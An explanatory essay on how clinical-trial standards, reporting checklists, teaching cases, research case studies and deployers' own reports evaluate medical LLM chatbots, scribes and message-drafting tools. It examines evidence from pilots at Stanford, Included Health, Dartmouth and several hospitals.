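# How business, information systems and health management research evaluates medical chatbots

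## Who evaluates medical chatbots outside machine learning, and what clinical trials require

A medical chatbot is a program that runs on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, and talks with patients about their health. One example is Dot, which the San Francisco health care company Included Health offers its members. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Included Health rolls out AI assistant for members with broad ambitions*, Dot reminds people about screenings, connects them to virtual care, starts referrals to local doctors, and hands the conversation to a human when it can't answer.

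The company Included Health (2026) announced in June 2026 that *NEJM Catalyst*, a journal for people who run health services, was publishing its account of how it developed and piloted an assistant for patients' routine questions. The company's summary of the paper offers managerial lessons, recommending a disclaimer on every answer and continuous quality review by people because it considers testing before launch insufficient. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a randomised study that Google and Included Health planned to run with consenting patients across the United States, which still needed approval from an ethics board when it was announced. A hospital could use the Catalyst paper to plan a launch, but it would need results from the randomised study to find out whether patients do better with the AI than without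 it.

Medical chatbots are one kind of LLM clinical assistant, a term for any software built on a large language model that talks to patients, or that advises, drafts or summarises for clinicians. Some assistants answer patients directly. Others draft replies to patients' messages, summarise long medical records, or suggest diagnoses and tests during a visit. The most widespread are probably "AI scribes", which listen to a consultation and write the note. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025), the report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, classes scribes, message drafters and appointment navigators as "hybrid" tools because they serve both the business of a hospital and the care of its patients. A scribe, for example, produces both a clinical record and a bill from the same conversation.

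That double character partly explains who studies these tools. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, but Angus and colleagues note that the law exempts administrative software, general wellness products and some kinds of decision support. No regulator requires anyone to measure how the exempt tools affect patients' health. Developers test the claims they want to make, which may concern subscriber loyalty or revenue. Hospitals often lack the money or expertise to evaluate the tools themselves, and Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, doubts that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinics. Managers and the business researchers who work with them are often the people with access to a deployment (the use of a tool in real care rather than in a test on written cases).

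### Five literatures and what each rewards

Business schools write teaching cases, which put students in the place of a manager, such as a hospital's chief information officer deciding whether to extend a chatbot pilot. A case is meant to produce a good classroom discussion, so it gives students enough facts to disagree. Open questions prompt better discussion than settled ones, so the writer has little reason to establish whether the chatbot worked.

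Information systems, a business school discipline, studies how people and organisations adopt technology, and its journals emphasise theory. Its best-known theory, the technology acceptance model, predicts whether people will use a system from how useful and easy to use they believe it is. A study based on this model can legitimately measure only whether people intend to use a chatbot, because that is what the model explains. A finding that patients trust a chatbot more when it gives reasons would count as a contribution even if the reasons were medically wrong.

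Researchers in operations management treat a clinic as a set of queues with limited capacity. They want to know how long each step takes, how many patients the clinic sees, and where staff time goes. For them, a tool that shortens every consultation by a minute has produced a result in itself, because the clinic can use that time for other patients.

Health economists ask what a tool causes people to do and what it costs. If possible, they run a field experiment, a randomised study inside an organisation's normal operations. Otherwise, they look for a staged rollout and use difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time among clinicians who got the tool and subtracts the change over the same months among those who had not yet got it. These researchers can be as strict about cause and effect as any medical trialist, but their outcomes tend to come from billing records and software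 logs, which cover everyone and cost little to analyse. Angus and colleagues note that companies in many other industries, including insurers, routinely run quick randomised comparisons of two versions of a business tool ("A/B tests"), while health systems rarely do.

Health management journals such as *NEJM Catalyst* are written for people who run hospitals and want to know what to copy. Many of the articles report quality improvement studies, which are evaluations that an organisation carries out to improve its own service, usually without randomisation and under lighter ethics review than research. Included Health's summary is typical. It ends with the prediction that organisations which invest in governance now will be able to extend AI into more advanced clinical uses while keeping patients' trust. An economist would want a comparison to support that prediction, but an executive may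 be content with a workable plan, which is more useful for some purposes.

These fields overlap, since physicians publish in management journals and economists publish in medical ones. But they differ in what counts as a finding, and this affects the evidence. Angus and colleagues report that the published evaluations of hybrid tools such as scribes deal mostly with satisfaction and workflow, and much less with quality of care or patient outcomes.

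### The outcome ladder

A hospital manager and a clinical trialist who both call a chatbot "effective" may have measured different things, so it helps to sort outcomes into six levels. Several examples below come from PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist visit and writes a report for the specialist. Tao and colleagues tested PreA in a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China, and Basu (2026) appraised the trial in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*.

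| Level | What a study counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Who uses the tool and how often. The adoption rate is the share of intended users who did, often counted as at least once. | Angus and colleagues put the share of adults worldwide who have used a mobile health app at three in ten. |
| Opinion | What patients or clinicians think of it | Patients with PreA rated ease of communication 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 with usual care. |
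| Work done | Time, volume, billing | Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 without. |
| Quality of decisions | Whether diagnoses, tests and advice are right | In a simulation, a rival chatbot that the developers had tuned on local doctors' conversations failed to suggest a test that the patient needed in 39% of cases. |
| Patient health | Symptoms, function, survival | Change in a patient's blood pressure over the study |
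| Harm | Injury or deterioration that the tool contributes to, and near misses | A person in a mental health crisis turns to a chatbot and gets no adequate support. |

A near miss is an error that could have harmed a patient but that someone caught, or that happened to do no damage.

A gain on one level does not establish a gain on the next. Consultations in the PreA trial became 28.7% shorter and patients liked the tool, but the trial did not compare diagnoses with a reference standard or track repeat visits or adverse events. Basu adds that the visits were already very short, so shortening them further is not obviously better, and that the measured saving excludes the time patients spent with the chatbot beforehand, when they took on part of the doctor's work.

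Harm is assessed as a separate level because an average can hide it. Suppose a chatbot gives ten thousand people slightly better advice than a search engine would, but tells three of them who are having heart attacks to stay at home. Average health might well improve, and researchers would find the three cases only if they looked for them.

Information systems research mostly measures how people use medical chatbots and what they think of them, while operations management research mostly measures work done. Economists also measure work done and occasionally study decisions. The rules of clinical trials are meant to make claims about health and harm believable, though trialists also apply them to opinions and consultation times.

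### What a clinical trial requires

Each part of a clinical trial is there to rule out one way of being misled.

A trial measures a chatbot's effect against a comparator, and the choice of comparator can determine the result. Specialists in the PreA trial rated the coordination of care at 3.69 out of 5 when they had the chatbot's full report, and 1.73 when the referral gave only the patient's age and sex. The comparison is legitimate because such referrals were usual care at those hospitals, but Basu observes that doctors will nearly always prefer a structured report to one with so little information. The gain would probably have been smaller if the comparator had been a one-page summary from a nurse.

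**Randomisation.** Clinicians who volunteer for a new tool differ from those who don't, and may be faster, younger or less busy. Assigning the tool at random evens out such differences between the groups, including those nobody thought to measure. The people who enrol patients must also be unable to see or guess the next assignment, or they could steer sicker patients into one group. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 2,138 patients to PreA alone, PreA with help from staff, or usual care. They also reported that doctors who took part saw 15.3% more patients per shift than doctors who did not, but that comparison was not randomised and deserves much less weight. When clinicians share an office and would pick up each other's habits, researchers can randomise whole clinics, or the order in which clinics get the tool. Angus and colleagues think such designs often suit AI better than conventional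 trials, which they consider impractical to demand for every tool.

A **primary endpoint** is the one result that a trial names in advance as its main test, though some trials, including PreA's, name more than one. Without it, researchers can measure many things and lead with whichever came out well. If a useless tool is tested on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls for trial reports to give the exact measurement, how it was summarised (for instance, as a change from baseline or a final value) and the time point, so naming "patient satisfaction" alone is not enough.

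**Sample size.** Researchers should work out before they start how many patients they need. For a comparison of two averages, with the customary 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number per group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups and d is the difference to detect. Put in the consultation times from the PreA trial (standard deviations of 2.77 and 2.25 minutes, a difference of 1.27) and the answer is 62 patients per group. For an event that either happens or doesn't, p(1 − p) takes the place of s², where p is the share of patients who have the event. To detect that a chatbot doubles a serious harm from 1 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 per group. The PreA trial had around 700. That is ample for minutes and hopeless for rare harms. Even if nobody among 700 patients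 had come to harm, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 230 or so. This gap explains a good deal about why studies of all kinds report time savings with confidence and say little about safety.

**Intention to treat** means analysing everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, whether or not they used the tool. Suppose a hospital offers a chatbot to 1,000 patients and 300 open it. Those 300 are likely to be more comfortable with technology and perhaps less ill, so comparing users with non-users brings back the bias that randomisation removed. Intention to treat avoids this by keeping all 1,000 in the analysis, but it dilutes the result. If the chatbot improves a score by 10 points in the people who use it, the average difference between the groups will be 3 points. That smaller number is the effect of offering the chatbot, which is what the hospital has to decide whether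 to do.

**Blinded assessment.** Knowing which group a patient was in may influence how people judge the results. Researchers can rarely hide the chatbot from patients, but they can hide the group assignment from whoever grades the diagnosis or reads the record. In the PreA trial, specialists could not tell whether staff had helped a patient with the chatbot, but they could easily tell whether the patient had used it at all. Two of the three primary endpoints were ratings by people who knew whether the chatbot had been used, which Basu regards as the trial's most serious limitation. The third, consultation time, came from platform and hospital records and is the most reliable.

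**Active collection of harms.** A study may report no harms because researchers defined in advance what would count, checked every patient for it by the same method, by phone or in the records, and found none. It may also report none because researchers waited for complaints and received none. Waiting for complaints will miss the patient who followed bad advice, got worse and went to another hospital. In 2025, Hopewell and colleagues added an item to their checklist saying that researchers should report how they defined harms and whether they looked for them systematically.

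Before enrolling patients, researchers enter the trial and its primary endpoint in a public registry. Anyone can later compare the entry with the published paper to see whether the endpoint changed. The registry also keeps a record of trials that are never published, which matters when a disappointing result could hurt a company's business.

Independence from the maker is a matter of degree in practice, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs. The firm rule is that authors must disclose who paid, what part the funder played in the design and analysis, and what they themselves stand to gain. PreA's developers had computing resources and technical support from WeChat AI, part of the Chinese company Tencent, and were in talks about commercial licences. In Basu's view, this does not undermine the findings, but it makes a closed tool harder for outsiders to check. A company's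 account of its own assistant in a management journal is even less independent.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that trials with inadequate methods tend to exaggerate the effects of treatment. A weak study of a chatbot is therefore more likely to overstate the chatbot's benefits than to understate them.

### Four reporting checklists

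Medical researchers use published checklists of what a paper must contain. Four of these are relevant to LLM clinical assistants, and they apply to different stages of testing.

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reporting randomised trials. It first came out in 1996, and the current version, CONSORT 2025, has 30 items that run from the title to the limitations and cover every element above. The 2025 version added items on how the researchers assessed harms, whom they included in each analysis, and what conflicts of interest they had. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorse CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, although the comparison cannot prove that the endorsement was the cause. An economist's field experiment is also a randomised trial and could follow CONSORT, but the organisations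 that endorse the list are associations of medical and science editors, and a business journal may never ask for it.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the CONSORT guidelines for trials of AI. Authors should state which version of the software they used, its inputs and outputs, how much skill its users needed, and how its output contributed to decisions. They should also report any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they did none. The version matters for a language model because a vendor can replace the model in the middle of a study. The PreA team froze its model before enrolling anyone. CONSORT-AI predates language-model chatbots, and its items extend the 2010 edition of CONSORT, which the 2025 edition has replaced. Hopewell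 and colleagues advise authors to keep using the existing extensions until they are updated.

DECIDE-AI is for an earlier stage, when clinicians first use a system on real patients at small scale. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare this stage to the first two phases of drug testing, which come before the large trial of whether a drug works. The 27 items emphasize safety and human factors, meaning how people and the system affect each other's performance. A comparison group is optional, and the developers may keep changing the software if they report it. Many pilots in management journals are at this stage, and DECIDE-AI would fit them better than CONSORT. The guideline's development also shows how far apart the disciplines are. Vasey and colleagues asked more than a hundred experts to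 rate 54 candidate items and dropped two after the first round, both about health economics, which many of the experts considered an entirely separate matter.

CHART covers studies in which researchers put questions to a chatbot and grade the answers, without involving patients. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, found 137 such studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date of the questions or the number of prompts. CHART's 12 items (39 counting their parts) call for the model's name and version, the full prompts and answers, the standard that defined a good answer, and a check for harmful or misleading answers. CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time.

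All four are rules for reporting, so they make a study's weaknesses visible but don't remove them. Hopewell and colleagues warn readers not to use CONSORT as a measure of quality, because it does not prescribe correct methods. Vasey and colleagues say much the same of DECIDE-AI, using the example of its item on learning curves, the change in users' performance as they gain experience. Researchers who never studied learning curves can satisfy the item by saying so and explaining why. Huo and colleagues add that no tool yet exists for appraising the quality of chatbot advice studies. A paper can thus follow its checklist fully without showing whether patients benefit. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* completed the CHART checklist and made patient safety its primary outcome. It graded the safety of the chatbots' answers, enrolled no patients, and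 cautions that its findings are not evidence of patient outcomes.

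## Teaching cases and researchers' case studies of single organisations

None of these four checklists covers the case study, a popular form in business schools. Confusingly, the term refers both to teaching cases, written for the classroom, and to research cases, which are qualitative studies of one organisation or a handful. For a research case, researchers interview the staff, watch them work, read internal documents and try to explain what happened. They also describe how they gathered the material so that readers can judge it. A teaching case may include invented facts to improve the discussion, but a research case may not.

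### Cases written for the classroom

Many American patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that the number of messages rose by 157% during the pandemic and has stayed high since. Clinicians often answer them after hours, and several health systems have bought software that drafts the replies.

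*Inbox Intervention* (Klinger, 2025) is a nine-page teaching case for the Harvard Kennedy School. Riverside Medical Center, a nonprofit hospital with money troubles and exhausted staff, is piloting an AI drafting tool. Response times and clinicians' workload have fallen, but then an AI-generated medical response leads to a near miss. Dr. Rachel Evans, the chief medical information officer (the doctor in charge of the hospital's clinical software), can expand the use of AI across clinical operations, pause the programme to reassess its safety, or continue with stronger human oversight.

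According to the Kennedy School's catalogue, Riverside and the case's other organisations, events and characters are fictitious, although the dilemmas and the technology come from real issues. The catalogue gives no figures for the two gains, and figures would not be evidence because Klinger could have picked any. The time saving and the near miss are both in the story to give students a decision to debate. If the tool didn't save time, they would simply vote to switch it off. Students have only one near miss to consider, whereas a real hospital could search its incident reports for similar ones.

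Harvard Business School prints a notice on its cases saying that they are not meant as endorsements, sources of primary data, or illustrations of effective or ineffective management. The Kennedy School's terms for *Inbox Intervention* deal only with copying, but the hospital in the case, Riverside, is described as fictitious, so the case can't be used as evidence that drafting tools reduce workload.

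Other cases about LLM clinical assistants have similar limits. In *AI In Electronic Medical Records*, a free teaching case from Virginia Tech, Parrish (2025) tells an openly fictional story about a patient who takes a new migraine drug and writes to ask whether it is causing her nausea. Her doctor opens an AI draft, deletes a passage that relies on old data, adds a paragraph on when to stop the drug, rereads the reply and sends it, and nothing goes wrong. Parrish then asks students where errors could have entered, and whether the doctor, the clinic or the software company would be responsible if a false AI summary harmed someone. These are good questions, but the story assumes that the doctor has time to reread every draft. Whether real doctors have that time needs to be measured.

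*From Paper Charts to AI Agents* is an undergraduate case about Epic, a real company that sells medical records software to hospitals. Its sources include trade reporting on Epic's strategy, Microsoft's product documentation and surveys of physician burnout. Readers would need other sources to learn whether the products work, although a real company's name makes such a case look more like evidence than Klinger's.

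Research case studies of LLM clinical assistants still seem to be rare in information systems journals. *MIS Quarterly Executive*, a journal for managers, has published *Leading AI Transformation at HCA Healthcare* (Schlosser and Westerman, 2026), but this is an interview. In it, Michael Schlosser, who leads digital transformation at the American hospital company HCA, describes how his team gets executives, staff and regulators to support its AI projects. Because he also co-wrote the piece, it is closer to a company's report on itself than to research.

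### How drafting tools performed in real and simulated inboxes

Hospitals had been trying out software like Riverside's for two years when Klinger's case appeared, and the measurements don't support the case's premise about workload very well.

Stanford ran one of the first pilots in the summer of 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 writing the drafts. Hu and colleagues include it among the 23 studies in their review. The 162 clinicians used a draft for an average of 20% of the replies where one was available. The time they spent reading messages and writing replies did not change. Their scores for mental workload and exhaustion fell, though only 73 of them completed the surveys and the pilot had no comparison group. On the outcome ladder, the pilot showed a gain in opinion but not in work done. Both findings may be right, since editing could be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long.

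The review classifies only one of its 23 studies as a randomised trial. That trial gave the tool to 25 primary care physicians immediately and to 27 others later, with 70 more as a comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a hospital that does not work in English. Clinicians there started from the draft 58% of the time, and those who kept a good part of it finished writing sooner. But they took longer to start, and total time in the inbox was about the same.

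Clinicians given a draft have more to read because they must read it as well as the patient's message, and decide whether it is any good. In another pilot in the review, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafting tools from 2023 to 2025, likewise reports low uptake in live pilots, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

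These studies timed clinicians, but Riverside's faster "response times" could also mean that patients waited less for an answer, which might happen even if each reply took clinicians just as much work.

Klinger's near miss is better supported by evidence. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested GPT-4 on 100 invented questions from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists wrote their own answers, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. They judged 58.3% of the drafts fit to send unedited, but thought that, if sent unedited, 7.1% could put the patient at risk and 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death, most often because the draft did not tell the patient to get care urgently. Since 0.6% of 100 drafts is less than one draft, the percentages must be shares of the oncologists' assessments, and the 0.6% may represent a single assessment.

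GPT-4 is now several generations old, so 7.1% is a poor estimate of the error rate of current models. Another result may be less dated because it concerns doctors. The replies that the oncologists produced by editing GPT-4's drafts were closer in length and content to those drafts than to the replies the oncologists had written by hand. Some of this resemblance was probably deliberate, since the drafts contained useful explanations for patients. But it is a concern for anyone inclined to choose Dr. Evans's third option, because a doctor who starts from a draft may leave out whatever the draft leaves out.

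### The Dartmouth estimate of editing work

In July 2026, a Dartmouth news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, made the stronger claim that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write replies themselves. The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not time anyone, and the release lists actual editing time as future work.

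What Seegmiller and colleagues did was compare drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. They split the clinician's reply into sentences, and a language model trained for the purpose searched the draft for matching content. This gives two numbers. Precision, P, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. Recall, R, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combine them in a standard score,

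F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and read it as the expected reduction in editing. The best commercial model they tried was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with a list of eight themes that good replies tend to contain. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43. A clinician who wanted to end up with their own reply would therefore have to delete about 80% of the draft and still write 57% of the reply. The reported F1 was 0.26, which is where the paper's estimate of a "25-26%" reduction in edits comes from.

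One clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as the draft for another, so the best model came as close to a given doctor's answer as a colleague did. A low score partly reflects how differently doctors write, and a good draft could get one.

The evaluation was also smaller than the release suggests. Nearly all of the 146,000 conversations it mentions were training data. The three test sets held 300, 300 and 100 messages, and the commercial models were tested only on the set of 100, which was partly synthetic. The release describes a portal that uses AI to draft responses, but Seegmiller and colleagues write that their hospital network does not allow their models on live messages.

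Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses in the release that drafts will help substantially once doctors need to edit less than 30% of the text. He also reports that physicians he works with estimate they save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The timed pilots are better evidence than either estimate, and they mostly found that drafts made little difference to total time. Editing a long, bad draft could plausibly take longer than writing a reply, but nobody at Dartmouth has measured this.

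More usefully, Seegmiller and colleagues compared the content of replies from clinicians and from three small open models that had no special instructions, counting how often each theme came up.

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models without adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
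| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models gave answers where a clinician would have asked a question. In one example from the release, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Most of the clinicians' replies in two of the test sets came from paid experts guided by the list of themes, so busy doctors may ask fewer questions than the clinicians in the table. The fault also seems fixable, since 29% of drafts asked about symptoms after the researchers trained the models on examples built around the themes.

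### Research cases and why tools go unused

Software logs can record that clinicians ignored four out of five drafts, but researchers have to interview clinicians or watch them work to learn why. In *When AI Writes Back*, for example, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 physicians about the ethics of AI-drafted replies, a subject that logs don't cover.

The most detailed recent example is *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, in which Cresswell, Rose and colleagues followed a 2025 National Health Service pilot of an AI scribe across two counties in the English Midlands. They interviewed 45 people, including managers, vendors, doctors and medical secretaries, and spent 16 hours watching 29 consultations at four sites. They spoke to users before the pilot and again about a month into it. The scribe was supposed to work inside the medical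 record, while a rival product that some of the hospital doctors used ran separately on a phone.

Usage figures would not show much of what the researchers found. The medical record and the phone-based scribe were not connected, so a hospital clinician copied a patient's history, medications and test results into the scribe by hand. The scribe's notes then had to be copied back by hand. Doctors also changed how they talked so that the software would pick up their reasoning. One GP spoke aloud "as if there was a ghost in the room" and felt more robotic as a result. Some doctors thought speaking this way made their consultations clearer, while others thought it distanced them from the patient.

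Several people in general practice gave up on the integrated scribe before the pilot ended. Notes contained errors, and some left out medication doses or relevant history. Users could not easily fix the templates, since the supplier had to validate and test each change. Clinicians and secretaries spent enough time correcting notes to offset the time the tool was meant to save. The notes were also slow to read later. One GP needed five minutes to read the record of a previous consultation, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. The message pilots had the same hidden drawback, as the software saved typing but added reading. None of the participants wanted a full rollout of the integrated system at that stage, though most thought it had a future.

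The interviews also revealed an argument over responsibility. Clinicians repeatedly wanted to adjust the prompts that controlled their letters, but according to one interviewee, the organisation refused because it had not signed off on what the AI would then put in them. Doctors liked the extra detail in the notes partly because it might protect them in a legal dispute. Parrish's students could debate responsibility in the abstract, but here the organisation wanted control over the wording while clinicians still had to check each note, and the resulting delays were one reason people stopped using the tool.

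In similar work by business school researchers in Singapore, *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, Yeow, Cleland and colleagues studied a hospital that extended an AI system called ChatAI to its physicians and nurses in December 2023, after a successful pilot. Misalignments are poor fits between a technology and the people and routines around it. The researchers began collecting data in March 2024, three months after the launch, so they had to rely on documents and people's memories for earlier events. Cresswell and colleagues avoided that problem by starting early. The choice of site also matters, because a hospital whose pilot had failed would probably never have reached the full launch that made this study possible.

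A research case can establish that something happens and explain how, and for some questions one good example is enough. For instance, the clinician with two unconnected systems is a counterexample to the assumption that a scribe ends manual copying. Estimating an effect requires knowing what would have happened without the tool, but Cresswell and colleagues had no comparable clinics without the scribe. They recruited for variety and continued until interviews stopped producing significant new themes, which is a sensible way to find the range of experiences but not to measure how common each one is. The users they followed described themselves as confident with technology, so other staff might have struggled more.

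Participants in the Midlands reported no material time savings overall. Cresswell and colleagues also cite a British study of scribes at several sites in which consultations shortened from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes. Both results may be right, since products differ and a month is a short time to learn one, but interviews cannot establish how much of the difference is due to the software. People's impressions are also an unreliable measure of time. In the Stanford pilot, clinicians cited time savings in written comments as a reason to use the drafts, but the logs showed none.

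## Reports by the organisations that deployed the tools

Stanford owned the logs, so it could check its clinicians' impressions against them. Outsiders seldom see such data, so most figures on LLM clinical assistants in everyday use come from the companies and hospitals that run them. People who built or managed the tool often write these reports. The reports can cover thousands of users, far more than an interview study, but rarely include a comparison group.

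### Included Health's pilot

Between June and August 2025, Included Health offered half of its patients an assistant built on GPT-4. Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* summarises the July 2026 *NEJM Catalyst* article about this pilot.

Before the launch, staff carried out a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a process could fail and ranks them, usually by how likely, how serious and how hard to notice each one is. They also tried to provoke the assistant into unsafe behaviour. A classifier then sorted patients' questions into standard, high-risk and emergency tiers. The assistant could handle standard questions by itself, while riskier ones were supposed to trigger a guardrail, a filter that redirects the conversation to human staff.

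The company trained the classifier on 200 earlier patient chats, which is not many for learning to recognise emergencies. If one chat in a hundred is an emergency, 200 chats chosen at random would contain about two.

For seven weeks, physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read all the assistant's clinical conversations every day. They judged 96% of its answers clinically accurate and found none that amounted to a diagnosis or left a safety risk unaddressed. The classifier sorted and routed 80% of questions correctly, and 65% fewer standard questions went straight to human staff. The guardrail failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, though the company says the assistant still gave those patients accurate guidance and directed them to appropriate care.

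In both its summary and its press release, the company gives these results only as percentages, without the number of patients, conversations or answers. If staff had reviewed 100 answers, a score of 96% would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 90% to 98%. With 10,000 answers, the range would be 95.6% to 96.4%. A service that opened its assistant to half its patients probably collected many answers overall, but it may have had few high-risk questions, which matter most for safety.

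It is also not quite clear what the 1.7% is a percentage of. Suppose patients asked 1,000 questions, 100 of them high-risk. If the guardrail missed 1.7% of the high-risk questions, it missed about two. If the missed questions made up 1.7% of all questions, it missed 17 of the 100, which would be a poor result. The company's wording favours the first reading. In that case, the classifier got 20% of questions wrong, but most of those errors were of another kind. Many were probably routine questions that it treated as risky, which wastes staff time but is safe. Some could have been emergencies that it classed as merely high-risk, which may matter for a patient with chest pain.

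The reviewers worked on the company's own quality programme and knew they were reading its assistant's output. The company does not say in either document what counted as accurate or how often two reviewers agreed on the same answer. A better test would have mixed in replies from the human support team and hidden who wrote each one, as Mass General Brigham did with its oncologists. Without a score for the support team, a manager can't tell whether patients got better or worse answers than before.

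The patients who did not get the assistant would have made a good comparison group, especially if the company had chosen the two halves at random, but it is unclear whether it did. Included Health reports in its press release that patient experience was "on par with the comparison group", but it doesn't identify the group or the measure. The 65% fall in referrals to staff may be relative to the company's previous classifier rather than to other patients, since the summary attributes the fall to the "new risk classifier". The company could have followed both halves for a few months and compared their emergency visits and repeat contacts about the same problem.

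Daily review probably also made the pilot safer than ordinary use would be. If the assistant had told someone to ignore a dangerous symptom, a nurse could have noticed within a day and contacted the patient. Reviewing every conversation daily after a full launch would be expensive.

### How Stanford arrived at $6 million

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) gives many more numbers about ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built for its own clinicians. ChatEHR loads a patient's record, which may span many years, into a language model so that a clinician can ask questions about it. Stanford also has seven "automations", fixed prompts that it runs on many records to find, for example, patients who may qualify for hospice care.

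Stanford opened the chat interface to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and became what Shah and colleagues call routine users, but only about 100 used the interface on a typical day. The adoption rate is therefore about 15% if it counts routine users, or 1.4% if it counts typical daily users.

Shah and colleagues estimate savings of $6 million in the first year. For the chat interface, they multiply:

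100 users × 3 queries a day × 10 minutes = 50 hours a day

50 hours × $120 an hour × 365 days ≈ $2.2 million a year

ChatEHR's logs support the number of queries, showing 23,633 responses in 84 days, or about 280 a day. The hourly rate is a government figure for physicians' pay in California. The ten minutes saved per query is an assumption ("If each query saves 10 minutes"), and the report contains no measurement to support it. The total would be about $440,000 if each query saved two minutes, and close to zero if clinicians spent the time they gained checking the answers.

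Other numbers from the same team show how uncertain the ten-minute figure is. One automation looks for inpatients who could move to a unit for less severely ill patients. According to Shah and colleagues, it spares staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day by hand, which used to take roughly four hours, or two minutes a chart. Shah Lab's web page *ChatEHR* gives a time of 5 to 20 minutes for what seems to be the same review.

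This transfer automation is the other large item in the savings. Shah and colleagues value it at $2.4 to $3.3 million a year from 1,700 transfers, plus about $100,000 of staff time. Adding the chat interface brings the total to $4.7 to $5.6 million, so these two tools appear to account for most of the $6 million. But the transfer money is nearly all new revenue rather than a reduction in spending, because moving one patient out frees a bed for a sicker one. The hospital has to spend part of that revenue on treating the new patient, and an insurer would count all of it as a cost. Staff were already screening charts by hand, so some of the 1,700 patients may have moved anyway, but Shah and colleagues do not report how many.

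They put the cost of running the models for the chat interface at about $20,000 a year. They mention the IT staff's time but don't price it, although development took about a year and a half and the acknowledgements credit 110 people besides the authors. The $2.2 million benefit looks so large next to the $20,000 cost mainly because that cost leaves out salaries.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They call time savings "soft" and note that saved minutes often come in fragments too short to use for anything else. They also had trouble valuing the hospice automation, which they estimate saves 6,570 hours a year, partly because Stanford has no hospice unit and can't easily earn money from the beds it would free. The automation may therefore add little to the total, even though it could matter a great deal to dying patients. About half the total comes from a tool for moving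 patients to another unit.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) used software logs from three hospitals in Taiwan to time nurses as they prepared notes for the next shift. In September 2024, nurses took an average of 3.45 to 4.32 minutes per patient, depending on the hospital and shift. From October to December, when Google's Gemini wrote the first draft, they took 1.17 to 2.54 minutes. Multiplied by the number of patients, the time saved came to between 474 and 981 hours a month across the three hospitals. Senior nurses had estimated that the old method took about five minutes per patient, somewhat more than the logs showed.

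The Taiwanese study also has weaknesses. Its baseline was only one month, and all three hospitals got the tool at once, so the tool's effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that changed in October 2024. Timing started only when a nurse opened a patient's handover form, so it would have missed any reading done earlier. Still, the study's hours come from recorded times whose accuracy readers can question, and Stanford's ten-minute figure has no comparable data behind it to examine.

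### How Stanford counted errors

Shah and colleagues at Stanford found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per ChatEHR summary. They define a hallucination as a statement with no support in the patient's record, such as a procedure that nobody documented. An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the record, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5.

They began with a tenth of the conversations between 9 September and 1 December 2025, which contained 719 summaries. Software cut each summary and the underlying record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each summary passage, it retrieved up to 200 of the record passages closest in meaning. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether those passages supported every clinically relevant fact and classified the unsupported facts as hallucinations or inaccuracies.

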